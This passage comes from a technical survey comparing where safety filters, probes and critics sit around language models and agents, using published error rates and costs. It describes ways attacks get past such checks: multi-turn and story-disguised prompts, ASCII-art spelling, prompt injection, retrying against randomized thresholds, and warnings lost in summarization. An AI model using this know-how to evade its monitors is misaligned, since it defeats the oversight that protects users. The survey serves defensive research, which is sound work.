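The selected probe matched Flash on short attacks and beat it on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did, and these are probably closer to what a determined attacker would send. A multi-turn attack is a conversation that starts out harmless or ambiguous and becomes malicious. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story around each harmful request.

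One possible remedy for multi-turn attacks is to track activations through a conversation. Das and Fioretto (2026) do this in *NEUROFILTER* for assistants that hold private information, such as medical records. Their filter measures how far the activations have drifted towards a privacy violation over several turns, even if no single message looks suspicious. They also found that the direction that indicates a violation depends on the context. For example, it may be appropriate to give an insurance agent a patient's insurance details but not the diagnosis, so an operator may need different probes for different settings.

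### What the weights assume about harm

To choose thresholds, the Google DeepMind team minimised a weighted average of error rates. Missed attacks had a weight of 5, false alarms on harmless security questions had a weight of 2, and false alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50. The data they used to set the thresholds contained short attacks and ordinary short prompts, so in practice they minimised

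50f + 5m

where f is the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts and m is the miss rate. One more percentage point of false alarms was therefore as bad as ten more points of misses.

This may look as if the team cared more about false alarms than about attacks, but the weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. Suppose a share π of requests are harmful, a false block costs F, and missing a harmful request costs M. The expected cost per request is then (1 − π)fF + πmM, and the two formulas lead to the same threshold if

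M/F = (1 − π) / (10π)

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the weights imply that a missed request is about 100 times as bad as a false block. If one in 100,000 is harmful, they imply a ratio of about 10,000. An operator who copies the weights without knowing π therefore accepts a ratio without knowing what it is. If the model would refuse nine out of ten of the missed requests anyway, a ratio of 100 per missed request becomes 1,000 per harmful response.

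The team had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1, and published those results as well. With that weight, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 70% of disguised ones instead of 42%. Its overall weighted error was lower than that of both Flash and Pro, whereas with a weight of 5 it was higher than both.

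However, the overall errors in the main results do not quite match the stated weights. Giving each set of attacks a weight of 2 and recalculating from the separate rates reproduces the published figures, 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 3.1% and 4.2%, which would put the probe further behind Flash.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a language model

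In the team's two-threshold cascade, the selected probe passes the lowest-scoring prompts, flags the highest-scoring ones and sends the rest to Flash. The best version had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

A planner can find the two thresholds by first sending every prompt to Flash, then moving prompts from either end of the score range to the probe, always choosing those that add the least error per Flash call saved. This is similar to the rule of spending a shipping container inspection budget where each inspection achieves the most. Some of these moves reduce errors because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, so sending more prompts to Flash eventually increases the cascade's errors.

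The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is weak. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the team traced the curve of cost against error on the test data, which may make the curve's best point look slightly better than it is. It also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best one, and luck in that selection accounts for much of the uncertainty. But the saving is so large that the cascade would be attractive even if it were slightly less accurate than Flash.

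An operator could meet an exact budget by switching randomly between two pairs of thresholds. The team warns against this because an attacker could resend the same prompt until it meets the more lenient pair. The section on costs recommended random audits when an operator can't check everything, but these have the same weakness if retrying is free.

### Reusing the guarded model's computation

A separate classifier has to process the prompt from scratch. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic looked for ways to avoid this added cost by reusing what the guarded model has already computed.

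The researchers trained their detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that people had written to attack other safeguards. The researchers compared how many harmful prompts each detector caught at false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, rather than at a single threshold. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counted as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

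| Check on the prompt | Extra computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Separate classifier with similar detection |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1% | Worse than one that adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | One that adds 2% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | One that adds 25% |

The computation figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. The probe with a moving average gives the most weight to recent tokens and keeps the highest value the average reaches, so its score is diluted less than an average over the whole prompt. The retrained layer is a copy of the model's last layer, retrained to detect harmful prompts, and it shares all earlier layers with the guarded model. Retraining more layers did not clearly help.

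A check that uses little computation can still cause a delay. The retrained layer can delay the answer because the large model has to read an added question about the prompt. A small separate classifier can avoid that delay by running alongside the model. When checking responses, the shared methods have an advantage because they can produce scores while the model writes, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one step behind.

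These methods also work as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and a share f of harmless prompts reach the second stage, the cost per prompt is about

c₁ + fc₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's computation and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as that model, the two checks together would use 5.1% of the model's computation. In the experiments, the best first stages cut computation by more than a factor of ten compared with running the largest classifier on every prompt, without much loss in detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest classifier alone, probably because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have flagged.

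These results don't measure how the probes would do against people who attack them directly, because the attackers in the data were trying to beat different classifiers on different models. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a cascade could be easier to attack, since a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong second one. Anthropic later built a production system with a probe, described in another section below.

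Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, read every layer of the model instead of one. Their most elaborate probe adds 35 million parameters to a model with 3 billion. They measured F1, a score that combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. The probe scored 72.9 after training on a different dataset, compared with 70.8 for WildGuard, a separate filter with 7 billion parameters. It scored 84.5 after training on ToxicChat itself. The source of the training data therefore mattered much more than the choice between a probe and a separate model.

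### Requests and responses compared

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is one of the few studies to directly compare the same detectors on both requests and responses, which can help an operator choose between an input check and an output check. It tested 23 detectors, including specialised guard models and general language models given a short instruction to label the text.

Their request set contains 1,100 harmful requests in eleven categories and 300 harmless ones. The response set leaves out hate speech and pairs the remaining 1,000 harmful requests and all 300 harmless ones with answers from a model without safety training. The table therefore counts only the ten categories that both sets share. Four guard models labeled the request and the response separately. The researchers scored these models on the response label, which makes them closer to exchange checks.

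| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught | False alarms on requests | False alarms on responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 95.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.4% | 94.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3B | 93.1% | 96.1% | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.0% | 95.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 73.9% | 69.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.2% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
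| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, the 23 detectors in BELLS-O caught about 84% of harmful requests and 87% of harmful responses. Most of the difference comes from four detectors that did poorly on requests, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Guard 4. About half of the detectors did slightly worse on responses. The results therefore show that responses are much easier for some detectors to judge, but not that they are easier in general.

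The wording of the instruction probably explains part of the difference. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 75% of requests correctly with the short instruction and 85% with a longer one, so the short instruction lowered its score on requests. The difference also varied by topic. Average detection of privacy violations rose from 79% on requests to 89% on responses, perhaps because a question about someone's browsing history can be innocent but instructions for installing spyware usually aren't. Detection of sexual content was almost the same on requests and responses.

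The responses may also be easier to judge than those in a real system. The researchers had another model paraphrase them, which removed some of the original hedges. When a well-trained model does give a harmful answer, that answer may be vaguer or less complete. Every item in both sets is clearly harmful or clearly harmless, while many real requests are ambiguous.

Disguises make requests much harder to judge. Waibl and colleagues took clear requests from their own set and disguised them with codes, role-play, rare languages and other methods. GPT-5.2 caught 84% of the harmful requests and flagged 8% of the harmless ones disguised in the same ways. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter built to detect such attacks, caught 86% but flagged 54% of the harmless ones. It seems to react to the disguise as much as to the request. When the researchers spelled out the request in letters made of keyboard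 symbols, the median detector caught only 12%.

Specialised detectors did better than general models on prompt injections, which are instructions meant to redirect a model and can appear in a retrieved document. PIGuard, a specialised detector, caught 92% of injections with false alarms on 0.3% of harmless texts, while the best general model caught 69%. The general models were at a disadvantage because they were told to judge whether a text was harmful, and many injections are not harmful in themselves. The result still suggests that the best detector for retrieved passages may not be the best one for user requests.

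### Speed and cost

The table gives measured times and costs for four of these detectors. The researchers ran Qwen3Guard on a rented graphics processor and counted only its computation time. They reached the other three over the internet, so those times include network delay.

| Detector | Seconds per request | Seconds per response | Cost per 1,000 requests | Cost per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
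| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.19 | 0.13 | $0.13 | $0.09 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.72 | 0.76 | $0.06 | $0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.04 | 1.12 | $0.49 | $0.95 |

Traffic affects a guard model's cost as much as the model's size does. When the researchers processed 512 items at a time on a cheaper graphics card, the cost of Qwen3Guard fell to $0.004 per 1,000 requests and $0.011 per 1,000 responses. But each item must wait for its batch, so batching suits a busy service better than a quiet one. In these batched runs, nine of the ten guard models cost more per response than per request, as expected, because responses are longer.

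Very small filters can run without a graphics processor, but they may catch too few attacks. The smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 22 million parameters, several hundred times fewer than Qwen3Guard. It caught about 44% of disguised attacks, averaged over four datasets, and flagged about 26% of harmless prompts in similar disguises. A first stage with that miss rate would limit how many attacks the whole cascade could catch, however good the second stage was.

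The chat example assumed that an input check costs 5% as much as generating a response, an output check 10%, and a probe almost nothing. Measured costs for shared computation and separate classifiers range from about 0.1% to 25%, so these assumptions are plausible. The example's false-alarm rates are harder to match. If the selected Gemini probe blocked requests by itself in this example, its 0.7% false-alarm rate would cause about 7,000 false blocks per million requests. Those blocks would cost 70,000 units, more than three times as much as the false blocks from the assumed input check. This is a good reason to use such a probe mainly to decide what a second check should read.

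### Written reasoning and tool calls

None of these experiments tested a check on a model's written reasoning or on a tool call just before it runs. Waibl and colleagues leave agents out of their benchmark, and Das and Fioretto study agents but filter the prompts the agents receive. The closest figures are Yang's miss rates for checks on agent actions, given in the section on costs.

The false-alarm rate matters even more for tool calls than for chat, because one task can involve many calls. If a check has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless call, it will interrupt 63% of harmless tasks that take a hundred calls. A rate that looks low on a benchmark of single actions could make an agent almost unusable.

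Any error rates for written reasoning would probably go out of date quickly, because OpenAI found that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

### Using these rates in a model

Miss rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the threshold, and sometimes on what counts as harm. Qwen3Guard, for example, labels some texts as controversial. It catches 94.9% of harmful requests across all eleven categories if those texts count as harmful, and 82.3% if they don't. An operator who combined the miss rate from the first rule with the false-alarm rate from the second would make the check look more accurate than it is under either rule.

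Benchmarks also contain a much higher share of harmful requests than real traffic, so their results are a poor guide to how many flags will be correct. If one request in a thousand is an attack, about 23% of flags would be correct for a check with Flash's error rates on short prompts, and about 12% for one with the selected probe's rates. Small test sets add to the problem, because a detector with no false alarms on 300 harmless items could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 false blocks in a million requests. To set a threshold for rare harms, an operator needs at least tens of thousands of ordinary requests.

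Tests that use a fixed set of attacks underestimate how often a check misses. In one experiment, the Google DeepMind team used an automated search to improve the instructions for a model that wrote disguised attacks. The share of attempts that got past the check and produced a harmful answer rose from 20% to 26%. If every request had a 26% chance of success, an attacker with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise, but it would still be far above 26%.

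The models also require the rate at which two checks miss the same item, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates. Qwen3Guard missed 4.1% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmful responses in the ten shared categories. If these misses were independent, 0.17% of harmful exchanges would get past both checks. But the misses cluster in the same categories. Qwen3Guard missed 12% of requests and 16% of responses about cheating, plagiarism and spam, and 9% of each about self-harm. Even if the misses were independent within each category, 0.36% of exchanges would get past both checks, about twice as many. The category rates are also consistent with a joint miss rate of up to 3.3%, in which case the second check would add very little. The BELLS-O datasets pair each response with its request, so a researcher could measure the joint miss rate by counting the pairs in which a detector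 misses both.

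## Experiments that change where the check sits

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in detector benchmarks by moving a check within a whole pipeline and counting what reaches the user.

### One filter in three positions

Hu and colleagues compared positions for Azure AI Content Safety, a commercial Microsoft filter that rates text for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm. They set it to block anything it rated medium or high. They sent each of their 1,250 prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, and annotators labelled every prompt and response on the same scale. From these records the researchers worked out what users would have seen with the filter before the model, after it, or in both places.

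These experiments use two main measures. Usefulness is the share of all requests that end with a harmless, relevant response on the user's screen. Harmful exposure is the share of all requests that end with a harmful response on the user's screen.

| Position of the filter | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,175 (94.0%) | 46 (3.68%) | 0 | 0 |
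| Before the model | 598 (47.8%) | 16 (1.28%) | 622 | 41 |
| After the model | 1,071 (85.7%) | 30 (2.40%) | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 573 (45.8%) | 12 (0.96%) | 651 | 65 |

No position is best on both measures, so Hu and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on harmful exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement that meets it. If the ceiling is 2.4% or more, that arrangement is a filter after the model. From 1.28% up to 2.4%, it is a filter before the model, and from 0.96% up to 1.28%, it is a filter in both places. None of the three arrangements meets a ceiling below 0.96%.

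These comparisons are matched because every arrangement processes the same 1,250 exchanges. The filter after the model was the only one to give a useful result for 498 requests, compared with 25 for the filter before the model. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers repeated the test on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, using GPT-5 to generate responses, a public filter built on the small language model T5 as the safety check, and language models as graders. Usefulness was 92.55% with the filter after the model, 84.31% with the filter before it and 83.20% with both. The later filter alone let through 35 harmful responses (0.65% of the responses shown and 0.62% of all requests), while using both let through 11 (0.23% and 0.19%). The two tests used different prompts, models, filters and graders, so their rates are not comparable, but the order of the three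 positions was the same in both. The order also held on the 2,853 prompts that the filter's developers had not used for training.

The gap in usefulness mostly reflects how the researchers score refusals. A refusal that addresses the request counts as useful, but the filter's stock message does not. Of the 622 requests that the filter blocked before they reached the model, 581 were harmful, and the model would have declined or safely answered nearly all of them in its own words. Filtering after the model leaves 473 more useful responses than filtering before it, and at most 41 of these are responses to harmless requests.

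Some operators are willing to answer a harmful request with a stock refusal. For them, moving the filter from before the model to after it prevents 15 false blocks but lets through 14 more harmful responses. The move is worthwhile only if a harmful response is about as bad as a false block, or less bad.

About half of the prompts in the main test were harmful, but real traffic is mostly harmless. Hu and colleagues therefore replayed 150,454 inputs from two days of production traffic, first with both input and output filters and then with only the output filter. The published rates work out to about 178 blocked harmless requests and 118 harmful responses with both filters, and about 140 and 120 with the output filter alone. On this traffic, adding the input filter was worthwhile only if one harmful response was worse than about 19 blocked harmless requests, compared with about two in the main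 test.

The figure of 19 is very rough. It depends on a difference of two harmful responses, and privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the traffic to check the automatic labels. The replay also did not test an input filter on its own.

### The model as the first check

Hu and colleagues suggest that the later position does well because the model's own refusals act as an earlier check. According to their labels, 37 of the 618 harmful prompts led to a harmful response without a filter, so the model had a miss rate of 6%. Even a perfect input filter would have blocked all 618 requests to prevent those 37 responses.

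It would also not have stopped the nine harmful responses to harmless prompts. In one example, the prompt was a single sentence that called the thumbscrew an early modern torture instrument. GPT-4 described how the device crushes fingers, and the annotators rated its response as medium violence.

The model's misses seem to overlap with the input filter's. Each missed 37 of the 618 harmful prompts. If their misses had been independent, about two harmful prompts would have got past both. At least seven did, because 16 harmful responses remained and at most nine of them came from harmless prompts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an input filter is weakest on the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

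The filter's misses before and after the model overlapped less than one might expect from using the same filter twice. It missed 16 of the 46 harmful exchanges before the model and 30 after it. If the misses had been independent, about 10 exchanges would have passed both checks, and 12 actually did. On ToxicChat, independence would have let 7 or 8 through, and 11 passed. The correlations were about 0.15 and 0.23, respectively, near the lower end of the range in the chat example. They are probably low partly because a request and its response are different texts.

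The output filter in these tests was also weak. It missed 65% of the harmful responses in the main test and 47% on ToxicChat. Set to block only the highest severity, it stopped none of the seven responses that annotators had rated at that level. The researchers note that both filters were designed for short texts that resemble prompts. The detectors in the BELLS-O benchmark caught an average of 87% of harmful responses, although those responses were more clear-cut. A filter built for responses could therefore produce much better results at the later position than this one did.

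Hu and colleagues limit their conclusion to chat, because an agent may act before a check reads its response. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another option for agents, which is to check the whole plan before the first action. Unlike a check on a single tool call, this also covers later actions, but it requires the agent to have a complete plan. The 6% miss rate does not carry over to agents either, because the researchers measured it on single chat messages, not tool calls.

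### Rewriting the response

Unlike an input check, a check after the model can repair the response. In the version that Hu and colleagues selected, probes first determine whether a flagged response needs a better refusal or a safe rewrite, and identify the topic. A small model, Qwen3-4B, then writes the new text.

In the main test, the filter flagged 120 responses. The system sent 83 for a new refusal and 37 for a rewrite. The filter passed 117 of the new texts and blocked three. Annotators judged all 117 safe and relevant. Usefulness rose from 85.7% to 95.0%, slightly above the 94.0% with no filter, because some harmful responses had become useful ones. No harmless request ended in a block.

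Harmful exposure stayed at 30 responses because the filter never flagged those 30, so the system never rewrote them. Rewriting makes each false alarm less damaging but does not directly reduce misses. It may reduce them indirectly, because an operator who can tolerate more false alarms can lower the filter's threshold. Hu and colleagues did not test rewriting at other thresholds.

Rewriting a flagged response took about half a second on average, not counting the filter's own time. When a language model, rather than probes, made the routing decisions, it took almost 14 seconds. On ToxicChat, rewriting raised usefulness from 92.55% to 95.99%, again with no change in harmful exposure.

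The usefulness measure does not capture everything users lose. The researchers reviewed 109 of the new texts and found that rewriting had shortened responses from an average of 382 words to 248, and that some texts related to self-harm had lost the details of crisis helplines. In another case, a user had written that Hindus are less intelligent, and the filter flagged a response that explained why this was false. The system replaced the explanation with a short refusal that mentioned its policy on stereotypes, and both versions counted as useful.

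### A gate in front of a weaker model

Cognetti and Krishnamachari seem to have found the opposite. They put their classifier, Jev, in front of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and blocked every request that scored 0.5 or more. The number of harmful requests answered fell from 527 to 17 of 720, and the number of harmless requests left unanswered rose from 3 to 27 of 250.

The two input checks had similar error rates. The big difference was in the models behind them.

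| | Hu and colleagues, main test | Cognetti and Krishnamachari |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| Harmful requests that the input check blocked | 94% | 97% |
| Harmless requests that the input check blocked | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| Harmful requests that led to a harmful response without a filter | 6% | About 62% |
| Requests blocked for each harmful response prevented | 21 | About 1.7 |

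The 62% is an estimate, because Qwen answered 73.2% of the harmful requests but not every answer was harmful. One of the researchers read a random sample of 40 answers and found 34 of them harmful. By this estimate, a harmful request was about ten times as likely to get a harmful response from Qwen as from the GPT models. An input check therefore prevents much more harm in front of a weak model, for the same number of false blocks.

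The two studies also count different things. Cognetti and Krishnamachari treat the model's refusals and the filter's blocks alike, so an input check is not penalized for blocking a prompt the model would have refused. They did not test an output check alone, so their results do not show that an input check is better, even for Qwen.

With their combination of an input check and selective review, described earlier, the pipeline answered 40 harmful requests and left 10 harmless ones unanswered. These results fall between those for the input check alone and no filter, mostly because the combination used a more lenient threshold on requests. For a fairer comparison, the researchers tuned both designs to leave 4% of harmless requests unanswered. The pipeline then answered 4.6% of harmful requests with the input check alone and 3.9% with selective review added.

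Even this small advantage may not be real, because they chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for the comparison. When they tuned on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, both designs answered 2.8% of harmful requests and left 14% of harmless ones unanswered. With its best thresholds, the design with selective review sent no responses to review.

The reviewer saw only the response, which put it at a disadvantage. The response to a request for where to find people to shoot received a harm score of 0.01. The reviewer blocked 13 responses with the original thresholds, and the manual audit found that six of them were safe. An exchange check might have done better.

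### Planted errors in a financial report

In longer tasks, an error can change form before anyone checks it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents to test this. A researcher agent takes figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's text.

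The experiment ran the chain on 140 questions, with 346 errors planted in the researcher's output. The errors changed amounts of money by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Each check used a simple program to compare numbers in the text with the correct values.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
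| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, the end check could only detect errors, not correct the report, send it back or block it, while the checks at the handoffs told the next agent which figures to use instead. This is like comparing factory inspectors who repair defects with one who records them and ships the product. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is probably variation between runs.

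In a separate experiment without corrections, a similar program found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final output. An end check that caught and corrected that many might have come much closer to the result for checks at each handoff.

The experiment also tests the idea that errors must get past several independent checks. Singh and Pawar take the share of errors that each check missed and multiply:

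0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

But 80 of the 346 errors (23.1%) got past every check. The product is wrong partly because of how the authors counted errors. Each factor should be a miss rate among the errors that reach that check, but the widths of the confidence intervals fit a sample of all 346 errors at every check. The next table compares the number of errors each check caught with the number still in the text at that point.

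| Check after | Caught, as a share of all 346 | Still in the text | Caught, as a share of those still in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last check caught few errors mainly because few were left. Errors also became harder to find once the writer had put them into prose, but the share found fell from 78% to 43%, much less than the published fall from 75.4% to 10.7%.

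The checks also missed many of the same errors. The first one missed 85, and the next two together caught only five of these. All three were copies of the same program, so when the first could not match a number because of its units or rounding, the later ones usually could not either. The later checks mostly caught errors that the first one had already reported and the analyst had not fixed.

Fewer errors reached the final report than got past the checks, because some errors disappear on their own when an agent leaves out a figure. Without checks, 39% of errors disappeared this way. If the 80 errors that the checks missed had disappeared at the same rate, about 49 would have reached the report. In fact 56 errors did, so perhaps seven survived even though a check had caught them.

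Singh and Pawar recommend spending on the first check before the others. That check found the most errors, but they never ran the chain with it alone. After the first check, 70.2% of the errors remained in the analyst's text, compared with 92.2% with no checks. The steepest fall came after the second check, so one check might have achieved much less than three.

The checks had access to the correct figures, an advantage few real checks have. Only one of 266 interventions was a false alarm, but in 87 cases an agent removed the wrong figure without putting in the right one. The reports' average quality rating was 3.93 out of 5 with checks at each handoff and 4.44 with the end check, although the rater judged only consistency and could not tell which figures were true.

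A check late in a chain can also become less reliable when earlier agents leave out safety information. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this using notes with a claim that someone had authorised a request and a warning that nobody had verified the claim. One model summarised each note, another compressed it for storage, and a monitor then decided whether to approve the request. When the monitor saw the original warning, it approved almost none of the risky requests. After the summary and compression, three different monitors approved 57% to 81% of them. However, the original warning also led the monitors to reject many safe requests, and one monitor rejected every safe request.

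### An end check that can send work back

Coding agents provide a better test of late checks because a checker can return the work for repair. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 designs on seven coding models. It used about 30 tasks each from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified, which covers bugs in real software. The table gives the change in the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models.

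| Design | Terminal-Bench, points | SWE-bench Verified, points |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start to check the work | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Agent rechecks its own work at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Separate critic reviews the work at the end | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The best results came from a late check, which is evidence against a general rule that earlier is better. The critic that did this check was a different, low-cost model that started with a fresh context and could run its own tests. In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL into Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that the original format leaves out. The agent fixed this and passed the task.

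Self-checks and the critic both ran when the agent treated its task as finished, so the difference between them comes mainly from who did the checking. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent tends to miss the same problem twice, as the copies of the program did in the financial experiment. The critic was also cheaper, raising total cost by at most 25%, while designs that rejected the agent's work and told it to continue raised cost by 48% to 76%.

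Zhang and colleagues also varied timing with fewer other changes. In two of the self-checking designs, they triggered the same message earlier, which left more time for repairs. The gain from rejecting the agent's work rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and from 4.1 to 6.2 on SWE-bench. The gain from asking for a recheck rose from 4.1 to 4.8 on Terminal-Bench and from −0.3 to 4.1 on SWE-bench. The earlier check helped, but by less than one might guess from the financial experiment.

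### Checks while the model reasons

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late checks when both can lead to corrections. Its system looks at a model's written reasoning at regular intervals. A copy of the model extracts the facts that a checking program needs, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the original keeps writing. If the program finds a violation, the system deletes everything after that point, adds an explanation of the problem and lets the model continue.

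The late version used the same checking programs, but only on the final answer, and started again if the answer failed. With up to four attempts for each version, the results were:

| Task | Checks during reasoning | Check on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a maze | 97.9% | 88.8% |
| Reasoning about a map | 85.3% | 74.8% |
| Writing verified code | 76.5% | 64.0% |

This is better evidence for early checks than the financial experiment, because the late check could also reject an answer and trigger another attempt. The comparison is still not quite even, because the system allows up to five corrections within each attempt, which gave the early version more chances to repair its work. Bhat and colleagues also chose tasks where a program can verify intermediate steps, and such programs exist for few harmful plans.

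*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) uses a simpler check for mathematics. A program finds equations in the model's reasoning and tests whether both sides give the same number, which takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. If the two sides differ, the program stops the model and prompts it to redo the step, identifying the wrong line but not supplying the correct result.

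On 2,700 algebra problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best of three models, from 45.2% to 48.2% for the second and from 23.4% to 24.8% for the weakest. The models wrote 6% to 7% more text. All of the improvement came from answers in which the program had flagged an equation. The program found an error in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and it can't detect a misread question or a bad method.

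Elimelech and colleagues compared their method, which checks early, with using no check. Their results show that an early check helps and adds little overhead. They did not test whether it helps more than a late check, which would have meant running the same program on finished solutions and asking the model to repair them.

Checking more steps is not always better. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent proposed several possible actions at chosen steps, and a verifier picked one. In single runs on 500 tasks, doing this only in the closing phase raised the solve rate by 1.1 points over the baseline, at 1.29 times the cost. Doing it at every step gained 0.5 to 0.7 points at more than twice the cost, and doing it at every fifth step lost 0.5 points. The baseline varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so these differences are too small to rank the positions,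 though the differences in cost are much clearer.

The researchers then trained a small model to decide when to look for alternatives. It did so at 3.4% of steps, which raised the share of tasks solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, averaged over several runs, and increased cost by 9%. On a subset of 202 tasks, a simpler version solved 72.3% when it intervened at about one step in 200 and 67.2% when it intervened at every step, slightly below the 68.5% solved with no verifier. Zou and colleagues suggest that the alternatives in real use were often too similar for the verifier to tell apart. The checkpoint formula discussed earlier assumes a perfect check, so it leaves out the risk of replacing a good step with a worse one.

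Nearly all of this evidence on multi-step work concerns wrong answers and failed tasks, but the system that Bhat and colleagues built treats some actions differently because of the damage they could do. It lets the model keep writing while most checks run, but holds any tool call that would change data until the check has finished. On AgentSafetyBench, a set of tasks with safety risks, checks based on a written policy raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, and adding checks based on each user's request raised it to 72.3%. The comparison was again with no checks. Because the policy was vague, the checks also blocked some tool calls that the agents needed to finish harmless tasks.

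## Anthropic's classifiers, and how each redesign moved the checks

Anthropic has moved its checks several times in a working product and has published the computing costs, refusal rates and results of paid attacks for four successive designs, which makes this the best-documented case of its kind. All four designs are meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls these systems Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block.

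### One check on each side of the model

The first design, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had one classifier before the model and one after it. At every token, the output classifier estimated how likely the finished response was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the response. A flag from either classifier ended the exchange rather than escalating it to another check.

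The system can't take back a decision to stop, so in use the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training on that score alone can be unstable because the classifier then learns from only one token in each response. The researchers therefore first trained it on the score at every token, then gradually shifted to the running maximum.

Anthropic built an early prototype of its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, and paid people to attack it for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten test questions by beating the classifiers. One attacker seemed to have done so, but a bug had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. The prototype was far too strict for a real product because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

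On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, an input filter mostly blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway. Here the attackers had written their prompts to get past refusals, so the input classifier blocked many that the model would have answered.

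A second version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and covered only chemical weapons. It increased the compute needed to run Claude by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

### Reading the request and response together

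Further testing showed that checking requests and responses separately missed harm that is visible only when the two are read together. The methods that got past the checks also tended to make Claude less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with another. An answer that gets past the checks may therefore be less useful to an attacker than an unguarded model's answer to the same request, but Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce answer quality less.

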